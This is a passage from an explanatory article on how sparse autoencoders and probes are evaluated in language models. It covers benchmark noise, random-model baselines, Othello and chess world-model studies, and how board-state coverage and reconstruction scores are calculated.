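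An edit that had no effect would score 0 for cause and close to 1 for isolation, so its average would be about 0.5. The strongest supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues tried reached 0.87, so the useful range is fairly narrow. An algorithm trained on 7,000 labelled examples chooses which features to copy, so a good score partly reflects that algorithm and not only the SAE.

SAEBench also tests unlearning, in which researchers suppress features linked to dangerous biology and check whether the model loses that knowledge and nothing else. All of these tests cover only concepts that somebody has labelled, a small part of what a language model represents.

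### How much the scores vary by chance

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits the benchmark, which Chanin co-authored. In one test, Chanin scored an SAE with about 65,000 features five times, changing only the random seed, which affects choices such as which examples to sample. Any difference between the scores was therefore noise.

The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score. The last column shows the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores that would be reliable if a researcher ran the measure once on each.

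| Measure | Average score | Variation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
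| TPP, top-10 | 0.025 | 39% | about 0.04 |

The smallest reliable gap between two scores is 3.93 times the standard deviation of a single score. Both scores are noisy, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of either score. The remaining factor, 2.78, is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence when the noise is estimated from only five runs.

For TPP at top-50, the smallest difference between SAEs that can be reliably detected is almost as large as the average score, so a single run is nearly useless for comparing them. These differences are large relative to the scores partly because the scores are close to zero. Chanin found a similar pattern on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama models.

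RAVEL's low noise is slightly misleading because it applies only to the combined score. The cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 across runs, while their average had one of only 0.001. If the two scores had varied independently, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013. They must therefore have offset each other almost exactly, so runs that changed the intended fact more often also did more damage to other facts. A single run is not a reliable measure of how often an edit will work.

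### Do scores improve with training?

Chanin also trained new SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. Four of them were chosen to cover two designs and two levels of sparsity. SCR and TPP scores at top-500 fell as training proceeded, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

Chanin concludes that the measures are flawed. This assumes that training improves an SAE, which is plausible because reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement all improved during the same runs. Training might still involve a trade-off, as larger dictionaries do when they improve reconstruction but worsen absorption. Even so, TPP rose at top-10 and fell at top-50 on the same four SAEs, so whether training seems to help depends on how many features the researcher switches off. SCR fell even at top-10, its standard setting, for two of the four. Simulated data,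 where the right features are known, provide further evidence against both measures.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. That weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs somewhat, because those are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The other three are absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

Developers often want to compare SAEs that differ much less than these four did. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, using three random starting points for each. For each of 34 scores (counting TPP at top-10 and top-50 separately), Chanin divided the variation into differences between variants, differences between starting points, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

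Only seven of the 34 scores reliably separated the variants, meaning that the variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in the score, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand simulated trials. Four of the seven are basic statistics that SAEBench was supposed to improve on: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between x and x̂, and the share of features that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement. The variants accounted for 16% of the variation in automated interpretation scores and only 5% in the original sparse probing scores at k = 1.

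The measures also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. With four SAEs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Across pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.44 for the very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, the correlation between sparse probing with one feature and with ten was −0.4.

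Some disagreement is unavoidable, because when four SAEs are almost equally good, small errors will change their ranking under any measure. But a developer who has tested a small change only once still can't be sure whether it helped.

### Can a partly random SAE pass?

Noise makes it hard to choose between two SAEs. A more basic worry is that an SAE might score well without having found the model's features at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by restricting parts of an SAE to random values and training the rest as usual:

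- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each feature fires are random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move only a limited distance.

These restricted SAEs scored surprisingly close to fully trained ones. The headline scores are 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (RAVEL disentanglement). Each restricted score comes from whichever version did best on that measure. The table lists each restricted version separately for one SAE design with an L0 of 160.

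| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE explains far more variance than the frozen ones, but it is also far from random. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training can turn it by up to 37 degrees. After a turn that large, 64% of the direction's squared length comes from the random start and 36% from training. The direction can then have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

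Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves only about 10% of the squared length to training. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but sparse probing stayed at 0.64 and causal editing at 0.68. They conclude that these two scores are insensitive to whether the directions are learned. That seems right for causal editing, but the sparse probing score may have had little room to fall, since Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing single entries of the raw activation without an SAE.

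Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs did score significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per version, the comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good. The headline gaps also look larger as error rates. A fall from 0.90 to 0.87 in automated interpretation means the judge is wrong 13% of the time instead of 10%.

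Causal editing was uninformative at the other two layers. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, and even fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. One SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance there, and its sparse probe did no better than guessing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

One defence of SAEs is that groups of features may carry meaning even if single features don't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five features instead of one. In the design shown in the table, the trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best restricted one 0.797. They count this against the defence because the gap is modest. But the gap is wider than with one feature, and the trained SAE is wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 20% for the restricted one, so the defence remains somewhat plausible.

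Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and their results support that description. An automated interpretation score of 0.87 is not evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features if another SAE with mostly random directions can get the same score. The difference between the two SAEs' scores is more informative than either score alone.

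Chanin ran a stricter check using an SAE with entirely random weights and a firing threshold set to match the original's L0. It did worse than the original on all six measures in the audit. Sparse probing fell from 0.86 to 0.74, RAVEL disentanglement from 0.70 to 0.29, and automated interpretation from 0.79 to 0.69, which is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". Readers who didn't know that a random SAE scores 0.74 on sparse probing could still mistake that for a respectable result.

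In another check, Chanin shuffled the SAE's dictionary so that each feature fired at the same times as before but had another feature's direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation didn't change, because they depend only on when features fire. Scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP fell sharply. The most repeatable measure in the audit, sae-probes, therefore can't detect a scrambled dictionary, but the two measures Chanin advises against can.

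### Can a random language model pass?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained their SAEs normally but randomised the language model. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, which are the starting lists of numbers for each token, and randomised the other weights in the same way. They also tested the models before any training.

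Heap and colleagues scored each feature by giving a judge its description and some passages with highlighted tokens, then asking whether the highlights marked where the feature fired. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, so SAE features from a language model that had learned nothing were about as easy to describe as those from a working one.

The probable reason is that a random transformer still preserves a lot of information about its input. Each token starts with the same list of numbers every time it appears, and the blocks only add to it. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on the word "the", and that description of the feature will be correct. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list every time it appeared, the scores fell nearly to chance.

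The automated scores were accurate in a sense, because the features were easy to describe. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs might have correctly captured the simple things a random network does. But it would be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence of something the model learned.

A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. It stayed low in the randomised models, where features tended to respond to one token or a few. Models with similar average scores can therefore have quite different features.

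Other evidence suggests that the scores can work. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. SAEs also did much better on trained chess models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues say they have not shown that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn.

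A random language model can't be used as a baseline for checking loss recovered. It predicts text very badly whether it uses its original activations or the SAE's reconstructions, so there is no performance to recover, and any number researchers calculate is meaningless.

### A random model that seems to detect sentiment

Linear probes have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the number of tests.

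*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But 200 independent tests of pure noise would produce about ten such results, and the researchers expected a standard correction for multiple tests to remove these.

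A probe trained on the random model's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Activations in a random network still depend on the words in the sentence, and words such as "terrible" are good evidence of a bad review. The probe can learn the link between those words and sentiment during its own training. Its success therefore shows that sentiment can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network computes anything about sentiment.

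### Matching the baseline to the claim

Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE and kept the language model unchanged. A good score for the restricted SAE doesn't show that it learned the right directions. Heap and colleagues instead used an unrestricted SAE on a random language model, so a good score there doesn't show that the language model learned anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other baselines, including rotated activations, partly trained models and models with one randomised block. Each isolates a different cause of a high score.

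| Baseline | What stays the same | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | architecture and text | Does the result require any training? |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | also the starting list for each token | Does it require more than the embeddings? |
| One block randomised | the rest of the trained model | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations randomly rotated | distances and angles between activations | Does it depend on individual neurons? |
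| Early checkpoint | architecture, data and some training | Did it emerge later in training? |
| Random or frozen SAE parts | the trained language model | Does it depend on what the SAE learned? |
| Shuffled SAE dictionary | when each feature fires | Does it depend on the features' directions? |

Suppose a probe on a middle layer predicts sentiment with an accuracy of 0.85, and somebody claims that the earlier layers compute sentiment. If a probe on a fully random model reaches 0.65, training improves accuracy by 0.20, and a comparison with that model alone would count the whole improvement as evidence for the claim. But if a probe on a model with random layers on top of trained embeddings reaches 0.80, then 0.15 of the improvement comes from the embeddings, and only the remaining 0.05 is evidence for the claim.

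An early checkpoint is a useful comparison when a feature is claimed to explain a particular ability. If a model learns arithmetic halfway through training, a feature that explains its arithmetic should become important at about the same time. A feature that was just as prominent beforehand may still play a part, but its presence can't explain why the ability appeared. Comparing the trained model with a random one would not show this, because the two differ in everything that training changed.

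One random copy isn't enough, because its score is partly luck. A researcher can instead run the same analysis on 19 random copies. If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would have the highest score of the 20 only one time in 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested probing results against random networks and found that this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of other effects. The paper still calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same network could all pass.

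## Why test interpretability methods on models that play board games?

A short program can work out what is on every square of a game board after every move, which gives researchers labels that ordinary text lacks. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello. But these labels are a fair test of an SAE only if the model represents the board, and researchers disagree about how fully these models do.

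### Models that see only moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares have discs but not what colour those discs are now, because a disc placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 40.

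In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers and 512-entry activations. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a model only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal just 0.02% of the time.

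Chess has more kinds of pieces and more complicated rules. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. These models, often called chess-GPT, read a game one character at a time. The 16-layer model plays legal moves 99.8% of the time. The 8-layer model, the size Karvonen and colleagues later used for their SAEs, does so 99.6% of the time. Karvonen checked a sample of 100 games, and each had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn.

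A model can predict random games using only the rules for legal moves, but it can predict human games better if it also estimates the players' skill. Karvonen found that a linear probe on the 8-layer chess model could distinguish weak players from strong ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 70% for a probe on a random network. The chess model therefore represents player skill as well as the board.

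### Reading the board from activations

Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe still had an error rate of about 25% on a random network, so the probe alone could not account for the low error. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a linear form.

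*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the problem lay in the labels. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with each disc labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, but only 75% with "black" and "white".

The change matters because colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

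colour = m × p

A weighted sum of m and p can't reproduce their product. Black discs have (m, p) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so any weighted sum has the same average for black as for white and can't always be higher for black. A nonlinear probe can combine ownership with the turn. The 75% is also about what a probe would get by detecting empty squares and guessing the colours of the rest, since roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game.

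Other evidence suggests that "mine" and "yours" are categories the model uses, not just convenient labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

Karvonen used the same coding for chess, where each square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece from either side, giving 13 possible states. Linear probes classified squares correctly 99.1% of the time in the 8-layer model, compared with 75% in a random network. Accuracy peaked at layer 6, where Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs.

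### What an intervention adds

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which you play Othello, hear legal moves called out, and then find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your game. You would naturally assume that the caller consults the seeds, and you could test this by swapping one seed for the other kind and checking whether the calls change to suit the new arrangement.

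Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the model finish its calculation. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Each wrong move counts twice because it displaces a legal one, so 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

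For boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average was only 0.06 errors. No training game could have led to such a board, so the edit probably did not just make the model recall a similar game.

Linear probes allow a simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activation at each layer:

x′ = x + α d

Here x is the original activation, d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors on average, and erasing one gave 0.02. An edit with no effect would have given about 2.7 errors in either case.

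The chess result is less clean. Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations to simulate removing it from the board. Without the edit, only 41% of the 8-layer model's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, usually because the model moved the missing piece. With the edit, 90% were legal. But almost every move the unedited model plays on the real board is legal, so the edit did some damage. In one example Karvonen examined, it also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

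These experiments are good evidence that the board directions affect the models' moves. They don't show that the moves depend only on the models' internal representation of the board, or how the models compute that representation.

### A fact about the game and a finding about the model

People use "ground truth" both for facts about the game, such as where a knight stands, and for the claim that the model represents those facts and uses them to choose moves. That claim is a finding about the model and could be wrong. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how a chess transformer imitates players of different strengths, treats whether a concept can be decoded and whether the model uses it to select moves as separate questions.

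Othello-GPT shows why tests of SAEs need to distinguish facts about the game from the features a model uses. "There is a black disc on D3" is a fact about the game, but the model has no simple direction for it. An SAE that had found the model's own feature for "my disc on D3" would do badly on a test for black discs, because that feature fires for black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. The low score would come from a mistake in the answer key rather than a fault in the SAE. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

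An answer key can also be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT has directions for which discs the latest move flipped, information that a description of the current board doesn't include. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc, the model's moves mostly changed to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped. An SAE feature for flipped discs would be a real discovery, but a test that listed only the contents of squares wouldn't count it.

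It is also unclear how finely to divide the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a separate probe for every square ignores that squares and colours are distinct concepts. If the model builds "my disc on D3" by combining a representation of D3 with one of "mine", we could reasonably count either the combination or its two parts as features, and an accurate linear probe is consistent with both.

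### One board or many local rules?

A game of Othello has up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work out the current board by updating it after each move, as a person can. It must use some other method.

The model may track the board with a large collection of local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron from earlier research with one such rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so other parts of the network must correct it when it is wrong.

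Singh and colleagues automatically searched for rule-following neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron would fire from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these rules. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of discs that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons associated with one of them. When that pattern was present, the square's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases. When only the other pattern was present, it fell that far in 9% of cases. So the rules affect the model's moves. But the probability usually did not fall that far even when the targeted pattern was present, and they infer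 that the model has other ways of predicting the move.

A collection of crude local rules could still produce an accurate representation of the board. According to Singh and colleagues, earlier layers build up this representation, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 then detect the board patterns that make moves legal. Much of the dispute is about whether the calculation is elegant, which matters for understanding the model but doesn't affect whether an SAE should find "my disc on D3".

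A more serious complication is that the model doesn't always seem to need its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes could read the whole board correctly and the earliest at which the model's legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Perhaps simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the model's moves late in the game, which suggests that the model has more than one way to compute them, like the network with two interchangeable components A and B.

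### Tests of the whole model

Researchers use probes and interventions to look inside a model. They can also check whether its predictions are consistent with a single underlying board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the share of legal predictions is a poor test of this. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that picks columns at random doesn't track the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns fill up only near the end of the game.

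Their own tests compare whole continuations of a game. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. When two openings lead to different boards, the distinction test checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after one opening but not the other. They applied both tests to Othello-GPT and to a second model that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games.

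| | Othello-GPT (random games) | Championship model |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Compression precision | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games kept legal when 10% of moves are replaced at random | 97% | 5% |

Othello-GPT, the model used in most interpretability experiments, does very well. The championship model fails, even though nonlinear probes could read its board with an error rate of only 9.4%. A model can therefore behave incoherently even when a probe reads its board fairly accurately. The championship model was trained on only about 112,000 games, so it may have failed because it had too little data, not because humans played the games.

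A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable. It tested whether a model trained on Othello would rely on the board when it learned a new task. The researchers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small sample, and compared its predictions for other games. When games reached the same board, the transformer's predictions matched no more consistently than an untrained copy's, scoring 0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The transformer was worse at separating different boards, scoring 0.62 against the untrained copy's 0.84.

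The models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained one model to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that the model recovers "enough of" the board to work out what is legal. If so, some facts about the board may be only weakly represented, and the lack of SAE features for them isn't necessarily a flaw in the SAE. But a model could also represent the board well and not use that representation when learning an unrelated task, so these results don't overturn the probe and intervention experiments on Othello-GPT.

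*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defends the more favourable view. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. This similarity would be a strange coincidence if the features had nothing to do with the game, but it doesn't show how the models use them.

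### Chess models under attack

In the hardest test so far, Balogh and Jelasity (2026, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*) trained 24 chess models and had a program play against each one. The program always made legal moves, but chose the ones most likely to draw an illegal reply. Every model eventually made illegal moves, including models that play legally more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games.

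One of the most robust models was trained on the same Lichess data as chess-GPT. The program forced it into an illegal move in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), by contrast, reports almost perfect legal-move accuracy on unfamiliar positions. The two results are compatible, because a model can choose legal moves in almost all positions and still fail in some that a determined opponent can find.

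Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the board found by probes has much influence on a model's moves. They chose moves to make the probe as wrong as possible about the board. Against the Lichess model, this led to an illegal move in only about 6% of games, compared with 11% when they played random legal moves. When the model played an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board read by the probe. They conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their models.

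That conclusion goes too far. Their probes read only the last layer, after which the model just converts the activation into a prediction. A board representation that earlier layers had already used might still be present there, and any confusion in it by then would not affect the move. Karvonen found that the board was easiest to read in the middle and later layers, and that editing it changed the moves. A fair test would repeat that kind of edit on the new models. However, the illegal moves don't depend on any probe, and they show that none of these models has fully learned the rules.

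*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) observes that there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a language model has a world model, and that different tests can lead to different conclusions. But a test of SAEs only requires the model's activations to contain the listed facts about the board in a form that an SAE could find, even if its world model is imperfect. The evidence that Othello-GPT and chess-GPT meet this requirement is strong.

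### Between toy data and natural language

Karvonen and colleagues place board games between toy data and natural language. With toy data, experimenters know every feature because they put it there, so they can check a method's answers completely. But they also decide how the features combine, so a method may succeed because the data match its assumptions. Othello-GPT, by contrast, learned to represent discs as "mine" and "yours" during ordinary next-token training, and it took two research groups and two papers to work this out.

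Models trained on natural language are the ones people care about, but researchers have no known set of correct features to check an interpretability method against. In chess, they can define hundreds of properties exactly, from the piece on each square to tactical ideas such as a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one), and label as many positions as they like with little effort. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their SAE features reflected surface details such as particular tokens, which a list of board properties doesn't cover.

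Small game models also take so little compute that researchers can train many of them. Researchers can change the game's rules and retrain a model to see which of its features change, but they can't change the rules of English to do the same with a large language model. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers of the same size on variants of Othello, separately and in mixtures, to study how one network handles more than one set of rules.

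## How are board-state coverage and board reconstruction calculated?

Karvonen and colleagues used the known state of the game board to define two scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Coverage measures how well single features match single facts about the board. Board reconstruction measures how much of the whole board someone could fill in from the features that are firing, given the facts that each feature reliably indicates. Both scores require a list of board facts and a rule for when a feature counts as firing.

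### The list of facts

A board state property (BSP) is a yes-or-no fact about a position. Formally, it is a function

g: {game boards} → {0, 1}

For the property "there is a white knight on f3", g equals 1 if the board has a white knight on that square and 0 otherwise.

The basic list for chess has one BSP for each combination of a square and a type of piece. With 64 squares and 12 types (six kinds of piece in two colours), the list has 64 × 12 = 768 entries. Othello has two types of disc, "mine" and "yours", so its list has 64 × 2 = 128.

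Chess also has a strategy list, with 140 entries. Twelve are facts about the whole position, such as whether the player to move is in check, still has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. The other 128 cover two facts about each of the 64 squares: whether the opponent threatens it, and whether the player can legally move there. Karvonen and colleagues chose the entries using their own knowledge of chess and earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. They made no strategy list for Othello because their Othello model learned from random moves.

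The scores depend on the exact definitions. The entry for pins, for example, counts only pieces that shield their own king. A feature that also fired for pieces shielding a queen would lose precision on this entry, although chess players call both cases pins. Castling rights depend on whether the king and rooks have moved, so for some entries the board state has to include a little of the game's history.

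### When a feature counts as firing

A BSP is either true or false, but a feature's strength can be any number from zero upwards. Karvonen and colleagues therefore convert each feature into a yes-or-no detector. If fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on activation x, and fᵢᵐᵃˣ is the greatest strength they have recorded for that feature, the detector is

φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t × fᵢᵐᵃˣ, and 0 otherwise

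Here t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a feature's maximum strength is 10 and t is 0.2, the feature counts as firing whenever its strength is above 2. According to Karvonen's blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the maximum comes from a sample of 256,000 tokens. The researchers try ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9, and usually get the best scores at 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

The post examines one chess feature, number 172, at several thresholds. A white knight is on f3 in 98% of the positions where the feature is active at all, and in all of them at a threshold of 0.2. A black bishop is on g4 in 79% of the positions where the feature is active, and in 98% of those where it exceeds half its maximum. So the same feature can reliably indicate the knight's position at a low threshold and the positions of both pieces at a higher one.

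Raising the threshold t can only remove firings, so recall never improves. Precision often improves, because strong firings tend to have a clearer meaning than weak ones. The scores therefore depend on how a researcher chooses t.

### Coverage

For each BSP, coverage takes the F1 score of whichever feature detects it best, then averages these scores over the list:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxₜ maxᵢ F1(φᵢ,ₜ; g)

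G is the list of BSPs and |G| is its length. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (all alarms + all true cases)

An SAE scores 1 if it has a perfect detector for every fact on the list.

As written, this formula lets each BSP use its own best threshold. But Karvonen and colleagues also describe trying each threshold and taking the best coverage score, which implies one threshold for all BSPs. Suppose the best F1 scores for two BSPs are 0.8 and 0.4 at t = 0, and 0.6 and 0.7 at t = 0.2. With separate thresholds, coverage is the average of 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.75. With a shared threshold, the averages are 0.6 at t = 0 and 0.65 at t = 0.2, so coverage is 0.65.

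Later researchers have read the definition both ways. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) chooses a separate threshold for each property, while *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses one threshold for all of them. Separate thresholds can never give a lower score than a shared one, so a small difference between two papers' coverage scores may come from this choice and not from the SAEs.

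A feature can have an F1 above zero without detecting anything. If it fires on every position, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positions in which the fact is true. That is 0.04 for a fact that is true in 2% of positions, but 0.67 for one that is true in half. Most piece-and-square facts are rare enough that this matters little, but some strategy facts are common.

The highest score a good SAE should reach is also uncertain. Karvonen's post points out that an SAE could reproduce the model's representations faithfully and still score well below 1, because the model may not represent each fact separately.

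### Board reconstruction

An earlier attempt to find board facts with SAEs influenced the second score. According to Karvonen's post, a researcher had looked for single features in an Othello model that detected the state of a square with both high precision and high recall, and found them for only 33 of the 192 possible square states (64 squares, each black, white or empty). Karvonen and colleagues dropped the high-recall requirement, influenced partly by research showing that chess experts remember realistic positions far better than random arrangements of pieces. Experts may store familiar patterns instead of individual squares, and a model might do the same. A feature for a pattern would reliably indicate each piece in it but would miss most other positions where those pieces appear.

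The calculation has three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find every pair of a feature and a BSP for which the feature's precision is at least 0.95. A feature may qualify for several BSPs or for none.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a BSP is true whenever at least one of its qualifying features fires. Otherwise, predict that it is false.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one in each position, calculate F1, and average over positions.

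For example, if a position has 20 pieces to find and the features predict 16, 15 of them correctly, its F1 is 30/36, or 0.83.

The second set of games helps catch features that matched a fact by luck in the first set, because they produce false alarms on new games, which lower the score. For example, a feature that fires only once in the first set, on a board with a white queen on d5, has a measured precision of 1 for that fact and for every other fact about that board. Cao and colleagues require at least 10 positions before they accept a match, but a feature can still pass by luck. If positions were independent, a feature with a true precision of 0.80 would be right 10 times out of 10 about 11% of the time, and there are many chances for this to happen in an SAE with thousands of features.

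False alarms can add up even when every feature is fairly reliable. Suppose ten features qualify for the same fact. Each fires on the same 19 positions where the fact is true and on one position where it is false, a different one for each feature. Each feature has a precision of 0.95, but together they flag 19 positions correctly and 10 incorrectly, a precision of 0.66.

The choice of threshold, t, is again ambiguous. Karvonen and colleagues' formula uses whichever t gives the highest F1 for each test position. This requires knowing the true board, so it slightly inflates the SAE's score. Karvonen's post instead describes calculating the score at every threshold and reporting the highest, and Yang and colleagues' formula omits the choice of threshold.

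### Both scores on the same 100 positions

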